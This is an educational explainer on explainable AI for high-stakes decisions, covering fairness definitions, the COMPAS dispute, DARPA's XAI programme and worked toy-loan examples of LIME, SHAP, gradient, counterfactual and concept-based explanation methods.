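# Explainable AI for High-Stakes Decisions: Safe Use and Fair Treatment

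## What is an explanation of an AI decision for, and who needs it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for explaining to people how an AI system works or why it gave a particular output. Interest in XAI is strongest where an output can lead to someone being denied a loan, a job, the right treatment or their liberty. In most of these settings, the AI system makes a prediction, and a person or a fixed rule then turns it into a decision. People want that decision explained for different reasons, and an explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another.

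### Models, scores and thresholds

A *model* is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case, called *input features*, and returns a number, called a *score*. Input features can be things such as income, debts, age or the pixels of an X-ray. The score is often an estimate of how likely some event is, such as default on a loan. A *decision threshold* turns the score into an action, for example by refusing loan applicants whose score reaches it and approving the rest. Developers *train* a model by running a program that adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible.

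Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands of dollars, and sets a threshold of 30. An applicant with an income of $45,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 45 − 20 = 25, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank's formula is an *interpretable model*, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation.

A large neural network also consists mostly of multiplication and addition, but it contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and the results of each layer feed into the next. Income no longer has a single weight to look up, because its effect on the score depends on all the other features. Nobody chose the quantities in the middle of the calculation, and most of them have no name. An engineer can print out every number in the network and still not know why this applicant scored 25.

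For models like that, researchers have developed *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure produces after training. Examples include a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down, and a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Because these explanations come from outside the model, they can be wrong about it. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

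*Transparency* means disclosing information about a system, such as what data went into it, how accurate it is, who is responsible for it and sometimes the code itself. If the bank kept its formula secret, its model would be interpretable but not transparent. A company could also publish every weight of a neural network without making it interpretable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, notes that researchers often use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" as synonyms for explainability. So when a study reports that "transparency" raised trust, it is worth checking what the participants saw, including whether it was a *global* explanation, which covers the model as a whole, or a *local* one, which covers a single output.

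### Three audiences

The *decision-maker* is the person, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge, who must choose whether to follow the AI's advice in a case. The explanation is supposed to help them notice when the advice is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means following it when it is wrong.

The *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, may want *recourse* or *contestation*, which Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Recourse is information that lets someone change a future decision, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got them to the interview. Contestation is the demand that an institution revoke a past decision because it was wrong. Someone who seeks recourse takes the rule as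 given and asks how to satisfy it, while someone who contests a decision needs evidence of an error and, as Huang and Grote point out, has to find it themselves.

The *reviewer* is an auditor, regulator or ethics board that judges the system as a whole, for everyone it may affect. Here the burden of proof falls instead on developers and the institutions that use the model, who have to show that it is reliable. Much of their evidence is how often the model was right on cases not used in its training, which they can measure without seeing inside the model. But a model can do very well in tests by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data and then fail in use. Some researchers use explanations to look for such failures. Others, Huang and Grote report, regard explanations as at best a sanity check and would rather put the effort into cleaner data or detecting inputs unlike those the model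 was trained on.

(Developers are an audience too, since they use explanations for debugging. They matter here mainly because they choose what everyone else gets to see.)

The bank's refusal shows how an explanation can meet one of these needs without meeting another. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were $5,000 higher. That is true, since 50 − 20 = 30, and it is good recourse for an applicant who can find a better-paid job.

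Now suppose that the bank's file is wrong, and the applicant owes $5,000 rather than $10,000. The correct score is 45 − 10 = 35, so they should have had the loan. The statement about income is still faithful to the model, but it encourages the applicant to earn more money for a loan they already qualified for, and nothing in it points to the debt figure. (A different counterfactual, debts lower by $2,500, would have been equally valid and might have prompted them to check.) Huang and Grote conclude more generally that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. The loan officer learns from the explanation that the case was close, but not that an input was false. An auditor can't use one applicant's explanation to determine whether the bank turns away more creditworthy women than creditworthy men.

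### What "fair" can mean

The auditor asks about fairness, which has several incompatible meanings. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) collected claims about explanations and fairness from 175 articles and found that many of the claims were vague about which kind of fairness they referred to and how explanations would help.

Most formal definitions compare groups that differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. They demand *group fairness*, which is equality between the groups in some statistic of the decisions. For loans, the main candidates are these:

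- Equal approval rates, or *statistical parity*: the bank approves the same share of each group.
- Equal true-positive rates, or *equal opportunity*: among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan.
- Equal error rates, also known as *error-rate balance* or *equalized odds*: the condition above holds, and among people who would default, the same share of each group gets a loan.
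- *Predictive parity*: among the people the bank approves, the same share of each group repays. *Calibration* is the related demand that any given score should mean the same chance of repayment in every group.

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs does not guarantee any of these, because another input may be a *proxy* that carries information about it, as a postcode often does about ethnicity.

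*Individual fairness* compares individuals rather than groups and requires that like cases get like treatment. Deciding which cases are alike is hard. Under the bank's formula, two applicants with the same income and debts always get the same score, which is fair only if nothing else about them ought to count. *Procedural fairness* concerns how a decision was made, including what information was used and whether the same rules applied to everyone. *Perceived fairness* is how fair people feel a decision or procedure to be. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, and Deck and colleagues stress that it need not agree with any of the formal criteria.

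### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between these definitions concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, based the score on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the scores in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They treated scores above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk".

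The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts. "Positive" here means labeled higher risk, so a false positive is an error that hurts the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Marked higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Marked higher risk, among those not arrested again (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
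| Marked low risk, among those arrested again (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those marked higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both cited correct numbers. ProPublica pointed to the error rates, which showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica accepted that figure in its reply, putting it at about 60 percent for both, but answered that the mistakes, the other 40 percent, fell very unequally.

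Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV the predictive value. Out of $N$ people, $pN$ will be arrested again, and the tool correctly marks $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them. For every person it marks correctly, it marks $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people wrongly. Multiply those two quantities to get the number of false positives, divide by the $(1-p)N$ people who were never going to be arrested again, and the result is

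$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and different $p$, they cannot also share both error rates. If Black and white defendants in Broward both had the predictive value (61 percent) and false-negative rate (37 percent) of all defendants together, and differed only in $p$, the formula would give a false-positive rate of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

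In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of this result that does not depend on any threshold. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be the same in both groups among people who turn out positive and among people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those two situations is nearly true. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's.

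Critics of ProPublica argued that 4 was too low a cut-off and that 7 would be better, but Chouldechova found substantial imbalance at 7 as well. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in the two-year datasets that ProPublica built, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The algebra does not depend on these percentages, but it does depend on the base rates being different, and "recidivism" here means arrest. If police patrol one community more heavily, its members will have more arrests for the same conduct, and part of the difference in base rates will come from the difference in policing.

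Which measure the courts should equalize depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false-positive rates mean that harmless people in one group are more likely to receive that penalty than harmless people in the other. But a high score may be a benefit if it brings extra support.

ProPublica found the disparity from scores and outcomes, without needing an explanation of how the scores were calculated. It reported that Northpointe shared the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary, so neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. Disclosing the calculations could have helped people investigate the cause and helped individual defendants find false entries in their own records, but it would not have settled which kind of fairness to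 prefer.

### Where the field came from

Programs that explain their conclusions are much older than this dispute. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an *expert system*, which is a program that reasons with rules drawn from human specialists. It advised doctors on drugs for blood infections and meningitis. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion and see the rules that led to it, or ask why it needed a piece of information and see the rules that would use it. Its builders hoped the explanations would help it gain acceptance. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Faithfulness was hardly an issue, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran. Even so, the explanations accomplished surprisingly little when Clancey later reused them in GUIDON, a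 program for teaching students.

Expert systems were expensive to build and coped badly with messy real-world cases. Machine learning replaced them with models that worked better but that nobody could read, and by the mid-2010s these models were spreading quickly. ProPublica published its analysis in May 2016. That same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. In August, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme that made "XAI" a common name for the field.

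DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability, and proposed three ways to ease it: neural networks with more explainable internals, better interpretable models, and techniques that infer an approximate, readable model from a black box's behaviour. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that this user would be an expert in the subject with no expertise in machine learning.

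*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the most concrete account of what explanations were supposed to do for this person. The user should come to know why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Gunning and Aha also held that only experiments on people could show whether this had worked. The program's teams were to compare users who had explanations with users who had partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary unexplained system. They would measure users' satisfaction, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times.

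The programme's studies eventually drew about 12,700 participants, most of them working unsupervised online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's later manager, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, and explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. But they improved performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The slides give no effect sizes for these lessons. They list developers, end users, and policymakers and regulators as the people who need explanations, but not the people the decisions are about.

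## How are explanations computed?

To compute most post-hoc explanations, a program changes some of the model's inputs, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Methods differ in which changes they try and how they summarize the results for people to read, so two methods can give different accounts of the same decision without either containing a mistake.

A small loan model makes the differences easy to see. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: $I$ is 1 if the applicant has a stable income, $D$ is 1 if they recently defaulted on a debt, and $A$ is 1 if they have lived at the same address for a long time. The score is

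$$f(I,D,A) = 30 + 30\,I - 20\,D + 10\,I A,$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 65 or more. The last term is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. Long residence adds 10 points, but only for people who also have a stable income.

Our applicant has all three: a stable income, a recent default and a long residence. They score 30 + 30 − 20 + 10 = 50, and the lender refuses the loan. With three yes/no inputs there are only eight possible profiles:

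| Stable income ($I$) | Recent default ($D$) | Long residence ($A$) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | refuse (our applicant) |

This model is small enough that anyone can read its formula, so nobody needs a post-hoc explanation of it. That makes it a good test case, because we can check each explanation against the formula.

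### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model, so it works on any kind. The idea is that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The procedure has four steps:

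1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make variants of the case by switching some components off at random, and run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few components, to the outputs, with the heavily weighted variants counting most.

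In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ is the list of 0s and 1s that records which components $z$ keeps. $G$ is the family of simple models allowed as explanations, and $g$ is one of them. The sum measures how badly $g$ matches $f$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, for example by ruling out any $g$ that uses more than ten words. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $d(x,z)$ grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly.

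The loan model has only eight variants, so there is no need to sample. Switching a component off sets that input to 0. If the weight falls by a factor of four for each input switched off, the best-fitting sum is

$$g = 23.6 + 38\,I - 20\,D + 8\,A.$$

A LIME explanation would therefore show income at +38, the default at −20 and residence at +8. For our applicant, $g$ gives 49.6, very close to the true score of 50. As expected from a local fit, $g$ is less accurate for someone with none of the three features, giving 23.6 when the true score is 30.

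The width of the neighbourhood also affects the explanation, and the loan model doesn't determine which width is right. If the weight falls by a factor of two instead of four, income becomes +36.7 and residence +6.7.

LIME is good at exposing models that rely on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere.

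A weighted sum can't represent an interaction between features, though. In the loan model, residence adds 10 points for applicants with a stable income and none for anyone else, and the +8 is a compromise between those two values. The choice of components also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no list of image patches can express the reason.

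The time needed to compute an explanation is the number of variants multiplied by the time the model takes to run on each one. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to process 5,000 variants for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Because LIME samples variants at random, it can also explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems in use, describes this problem as structural.

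### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. When the method is applied to a model, the inputs are the participants and the score is the proceeds. The calculation also needs a *reference*, a starting point that represents knowing nothing about the applicant. Here the reference is an applicant with all three inputs at 0, who scores 30. Our applicant scores 50, so the method divides the 20-point difference among the three inputs.

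Now turn the reference applicant into the real one by changing one input at a time, and credit each input with the change in score it produces. The result depends on the order. If income changes before residence, income adds 30 and residence then adds 10. If residence changes first, it adds nothing, and income then adds 40. The default costs 20 points whenever it comes. Shapley's solution is to average over every order, and since income comes before residence in exactly half of them, the attributions are:

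- stable income: (30 + 40)/2 = **+35**
- recent default: **−20**
- long residence: (10 + 0)/2 = **+5**

They add up to the 20 points. The general formula for the attribution $\phi_i$ of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that does not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it. $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

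Researchers had used Shapley values on models before, but *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them popular under the name SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"). It showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce a constant plus one number per input, and proved that Shapley values are the only such numbers that satisfy all three of the following conditions. *Local accuracy* requires the constant and the numbers to add up to the model's output, which the LIME fit above misses by 0.4. *Missingness* requires an input that is absent from the case to get zero. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall.

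Lundberg and Lee also showed how to get Shapley values out of a LIME-style fit by replacing LIME's rule-of-thumb weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs and $|z'|$ is how many of them keep the applicant's value. The weight is infinite when none or all of them do, which forces the fit to match the reference score and the applicant's score exactly. In the loan model, the six remaining variants all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns +35, −20 and +5. The name for this version is Kernel SHAP.

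Exact calculation needs the score for each of the $2^M$ subsets of a model's $M$ inputs, which means eight subsets for the loan model and over a billion for a model with 30 inputs. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets, which introduces some error. Models built from many decision trees, which are common in lending, are an exception. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an exact and efficient algorithm exists for them, but that SHAP requires a lot of computation for other models. Fraud screening has to produce an explanation within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained a second model to predict the attributions in a single step.

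Attributions divide up an existing score, but people easily misread them as predictions of how the score would change if an input changed. Residence has an attribution of +5, but if our applicant moved house they would lose 10 points. The calculation also doesn't use the threshold of 65, so the applicant can't learn from the attributions alone what would have been enough to reach it.

### The reference is a choice

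The all-zeros reference describes a person with no stable income, no recent default and a short residence. This person is a strange comparison for our applicant, and the lender would refuse them too. Suppose we instead use a typical approved applicant, who has a stable income, no recent default and a long residence, and who scores 70. Our applicant differs from this person only in the default, so the attributions are now 0 for income, −20 for the default and 0 for residence.

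Stable income has gone from the biggest factor in the explanation to no factor at all, even though the model, the applicant and the method didn't change. Both sets of numbers are correct, but one shows why the applicant scored 50 rather than 30, and the other shows why they scored 50 rather than 70.

The table adds two more versions. In the third row, the reference is the average over all eight profiles, assuming they are equally common. In the last row, the calculation explains the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score.

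| Output explained | Reference | Income | Default | Residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | All zeros (30) | +35 | −20 | +5 | +20 |
| Score | Approved applicant (70) | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Score | Average profile (37.5) | +18.75 | −10 | +3.75 | +12.5 |
| Decision | All zeros (refused) | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 | 0 |

The default contributes only −10 relative to the average because half of the people in that average also have a default. In the last row, residence and income matter equally because approval requires both. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the choice of output (a probability, its log-odds or a yes/no decision) could change the signs of attributions and even which input came out as most important.

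Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof doesn't rule all this out, because it applies only once someone has defined what it means for an input to be "missing". In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) listed several definitions researchers had used. These gave such different results that they considered the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice. The loan example uses the version they recommend, Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing inputs with those of one reference case.

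A popular alternative sets $v(S)$ to the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$. This can give credit to an input that the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model's output is $y^2$, which does not depend on a second input, $x$. But the high value of $x$ occurs only with the high value of $y$, so the two inputs each get an attribution of 11.25.

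The lender's data might include postcodes, which its formula ignores. If everyone with a recent default lived in one postcode and nobody else lived there, this version of SHAP would give the postcode exactly as much blame as the default. That would mislead an auditor checking whether the formula uses postcodes, but it would correctly show one studying the data that postcodes carry information about the scores. Researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

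There is no general rule for picking a reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the choice as difficult and all zeros as a common option. It also shows that if the reference is an average person, someone of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single reference case only when there is an "informative" one. The choice also affects how clear people find the result. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave analysts attributions from eight versions of the Shapley calculation, all displayed in the same way. The analysts tended to find the all-zeros version confusing. The clearest version filled in each missing input separately with values drawn from the data.

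American lenders face a choice of reference when they tell applicants why they were turned down. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that official commentary on the credit rules gives two example methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Approved applicants seem the more natural comparison for someone who wants to know why they were refused when others were not. With either method, an attribution is incomplete unless the reader knows which reference was used.

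### Gradients and saliency maps

An image can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, far too many to switch on and off in combination. For neural networks, a shortcut is to use the *gradient* of a score, which is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is how fast the score would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. Training a network already requires gradients, so software that computes them quickly is always available.

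Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make *saliency maps*, pictures in which a pixel is bright if the score is sensitive to it. The brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|,$$

where $S$ is the network's score for a class such as "dog", and $x_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) at that pixel. The cost is one backward pass through the network, which is very little.

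If we let the loan model's inputs take any value between 0 and 1, we can calculate its gradient too. For our applicant, the slope is 30 + 10·$A$ = 40 for income, −20 for the default and 10·$I$ = 10 for residence. LIME approaches the same values as its neighbourhood shrinks. A saliency map drops the signs and shows 40, 20 and 10. Income would be brightest on the map, even though the application was refused and income was the applicant's greatest strength.

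A slope also describes only tiny changes, and nobody can have slightly less of a recent default. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the case $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. Starting from all zeros, the loan model gives +35, −20 and +5, the same as the Shapley values, although for most models the two methods disagree. The problem of the reference comes back with it. If the reference for an X-ray is a black image, then every black pixel in the X-ray gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the darkness of that region matters to the diagnosis.

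Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with a later stage of the network instead of raw pixels. Image networks of the *convolutional* type produce *feature maps*, which are coarse grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds the maps together:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big).$$

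$F^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $F^k_{ij}$ is one of its $Z$ cells, and $y$ is the score for the class being explained. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average slope of the score with respect to that map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $L$ shows only evidence for the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, $L$ was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges and lays over the image as a heat map. On a photo of a cat and a dog, some earlier gradient methods gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal each time. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

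A heat map shows which parts of an image the network used as evidence. Sometimes that is all a doctor needs, for example to notice that the network wrongly relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. But if the map highlights the left lung, the doctor still does not know whether the network responded to a shadow, an edge or the texture of the tissue. Each map covers only one image, so anyone who wants to know how the network treats pneumonia in general has to look through many maps and form their own impression.

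### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people the smallest change that would have produced a different result. To find this change for the loan applicant, a program can try each possible change in turn. Without a stable income, the applicant would score 10, and with a short residence, they would score 40. Without the default, they would score 70, and the lender would approve the loan. This is the only counterfactual, because only one of the eight profiles passes.

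For models with more inputs, Wachter and colleagues search for the altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

The first term is small when the model's output for $x'$ is close to the desired output $y'$, and the second is small when $x'$ is close to the real case $x$. The program keeps raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input $k$ normally varies between people, so a change of 1,000 dollars in income adds less to the second term than a change of 1,000 in the number of credit cards. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change few inputs, which are easier to explain. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, and Wachter and colleagues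 recommend giving people several.

The choice of distance measure affects the explanation, as the choice of reference does in SHAP. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple squared distance, the answers included impossible values for race, such as 0.3 or −1.0, where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 led to impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 and −1.6. The distance in the formula above produced sensible statements, for example that one Black student would have received an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

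That student can retake the exam but can't become white. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to things that a person can change:

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+a) = \text{approve} \ \text{ and } \ a \in \text{Feasible}(x).$$

Here $a$ is a set of changes to the inputs, $\text{cost}(a;x)$ is how hard those changes would be for this person, and $\text{Feasible}(x)$ contains only the changes this person could make. The paper's software can list several options, such as cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000 *or* going from five credit cards to three. In the paper's experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second per person. It only works for models that are essentially weighted sums.

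The software can also prove that there is no solution. In the loan example, if the applicant can't undo the default, no feasible change gets them to 65, and the most useful advice is to wait until the default no longer counts as recent. The proof is only as reliable as the list of feasible changes, which somebody has to write. If the list is too generous, applicants can appear to have options that they don't realistically have. Ustun and colleagues describe a model that technically offers everyone a way to be approved, but requires some people to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

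Explanations meant for recourse should leave out factors people can't change, but this can hide what someone needs to contest a decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a credit applicant who is told they would have been successful if they were 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, but they could use that explanation in court as evidence of age discrimination.

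The method of Wachter and colleagues also treats inputs as if they could change independently. Suppose another applicant has a long residence and no default but no stable income, and scores 30. The counterfactual is that a stable income would bring them to 70. But if the only steady job they can find is in another city, they will have to move, lose the points for residence, and score 60. Avoiding such bad advice requires a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which Wachter and colleagues thought was too much to expect lenders to build and explain to the public. They also argued that independence is a reasonable assumption when checking a file for errors, since a mistake in one entry need not affect the others.

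### Similar cases and named concepts

*Example-based* explanations show people other cases. The simplest kind retrieves the past cases most similar to the current one and their outcomes. A loan officer might see that 12 of 40 past borrowers with our applicant's profile failed to repay. This helps the officer judge whether the prediction is plausible, but it does not show which input mattered. Showing the most similar case with the opposite result helps more. For our applicant, this would be someone with a stable income, a long residence and no default. The example then also serves as a counterfactual, with the advantage that the person is real.

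Retrieving similar cases takes little computation, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and showing real people's files raises privacy problems. Another kind of example-based explanation shows the training cases that most influenced the model's output, which take more computation to find. The exact method is to remove one training case, retrain the model and measure how the prediction changes, then repeat this for every other case. This takes too much computation for a large model, so programs estimate the effect of removing each case instead.

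*Concept-based* explanations try to describe a network in terms of ideas that people use, such as stripes, when its actual inputs are pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called their method TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. They collect perhaps 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run them all through the network, and record the numbers inside one of its layers. A simple classifier then learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones using those numbers. The direction that points from "random" towards "striped" is the concept vector $v_C$. For a picture $x$,

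$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S_C(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}},$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of numbers in that layer, $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for "zebra", and $\nabla h$ is its gradient. $S_C(x)$ is positive if making the picture slightly more "striped" inside the network would raise the zebra score.

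Training on any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the result only if the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. The direction also reflects whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the user intended. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes.

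The loan model has no hidden layers, but the arithmetic can be applied to its inputs instead. If an officer defines "settled" people by collecting examples with both a stable income and a long residence, the concept vector points equally towards $I$ and $A$, roughly (0.71, 0, 0.71). Multiplying it by our applicant's gradient (40, −20, 10) gives about +35. The result is positive for all eight profiles, so the TCAV score is 1. Being more settled therefore always helps, but the score doesn't measure how much, because TCAV only counts signs.

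This kind of result is more useful to a reviewer than to an applicant because it concerns a whole class of decisions. Producing it requires access to the network's internals, and it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests using such methods to look for proxies for caste in data without caste labels.

### What people use in practice

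The original papers on these methods date from 2013 to 2018, and SHAP and LIME still dominate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe Shapley values as the de facto standard for tabular data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP are the most studied post-hoc methods in credit scoring research. Among 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 of the user studies it covered and Grad-CAM in seven. In 55 of the studies, the system used only one explanation method, so participants could not see whether another method disagreed.

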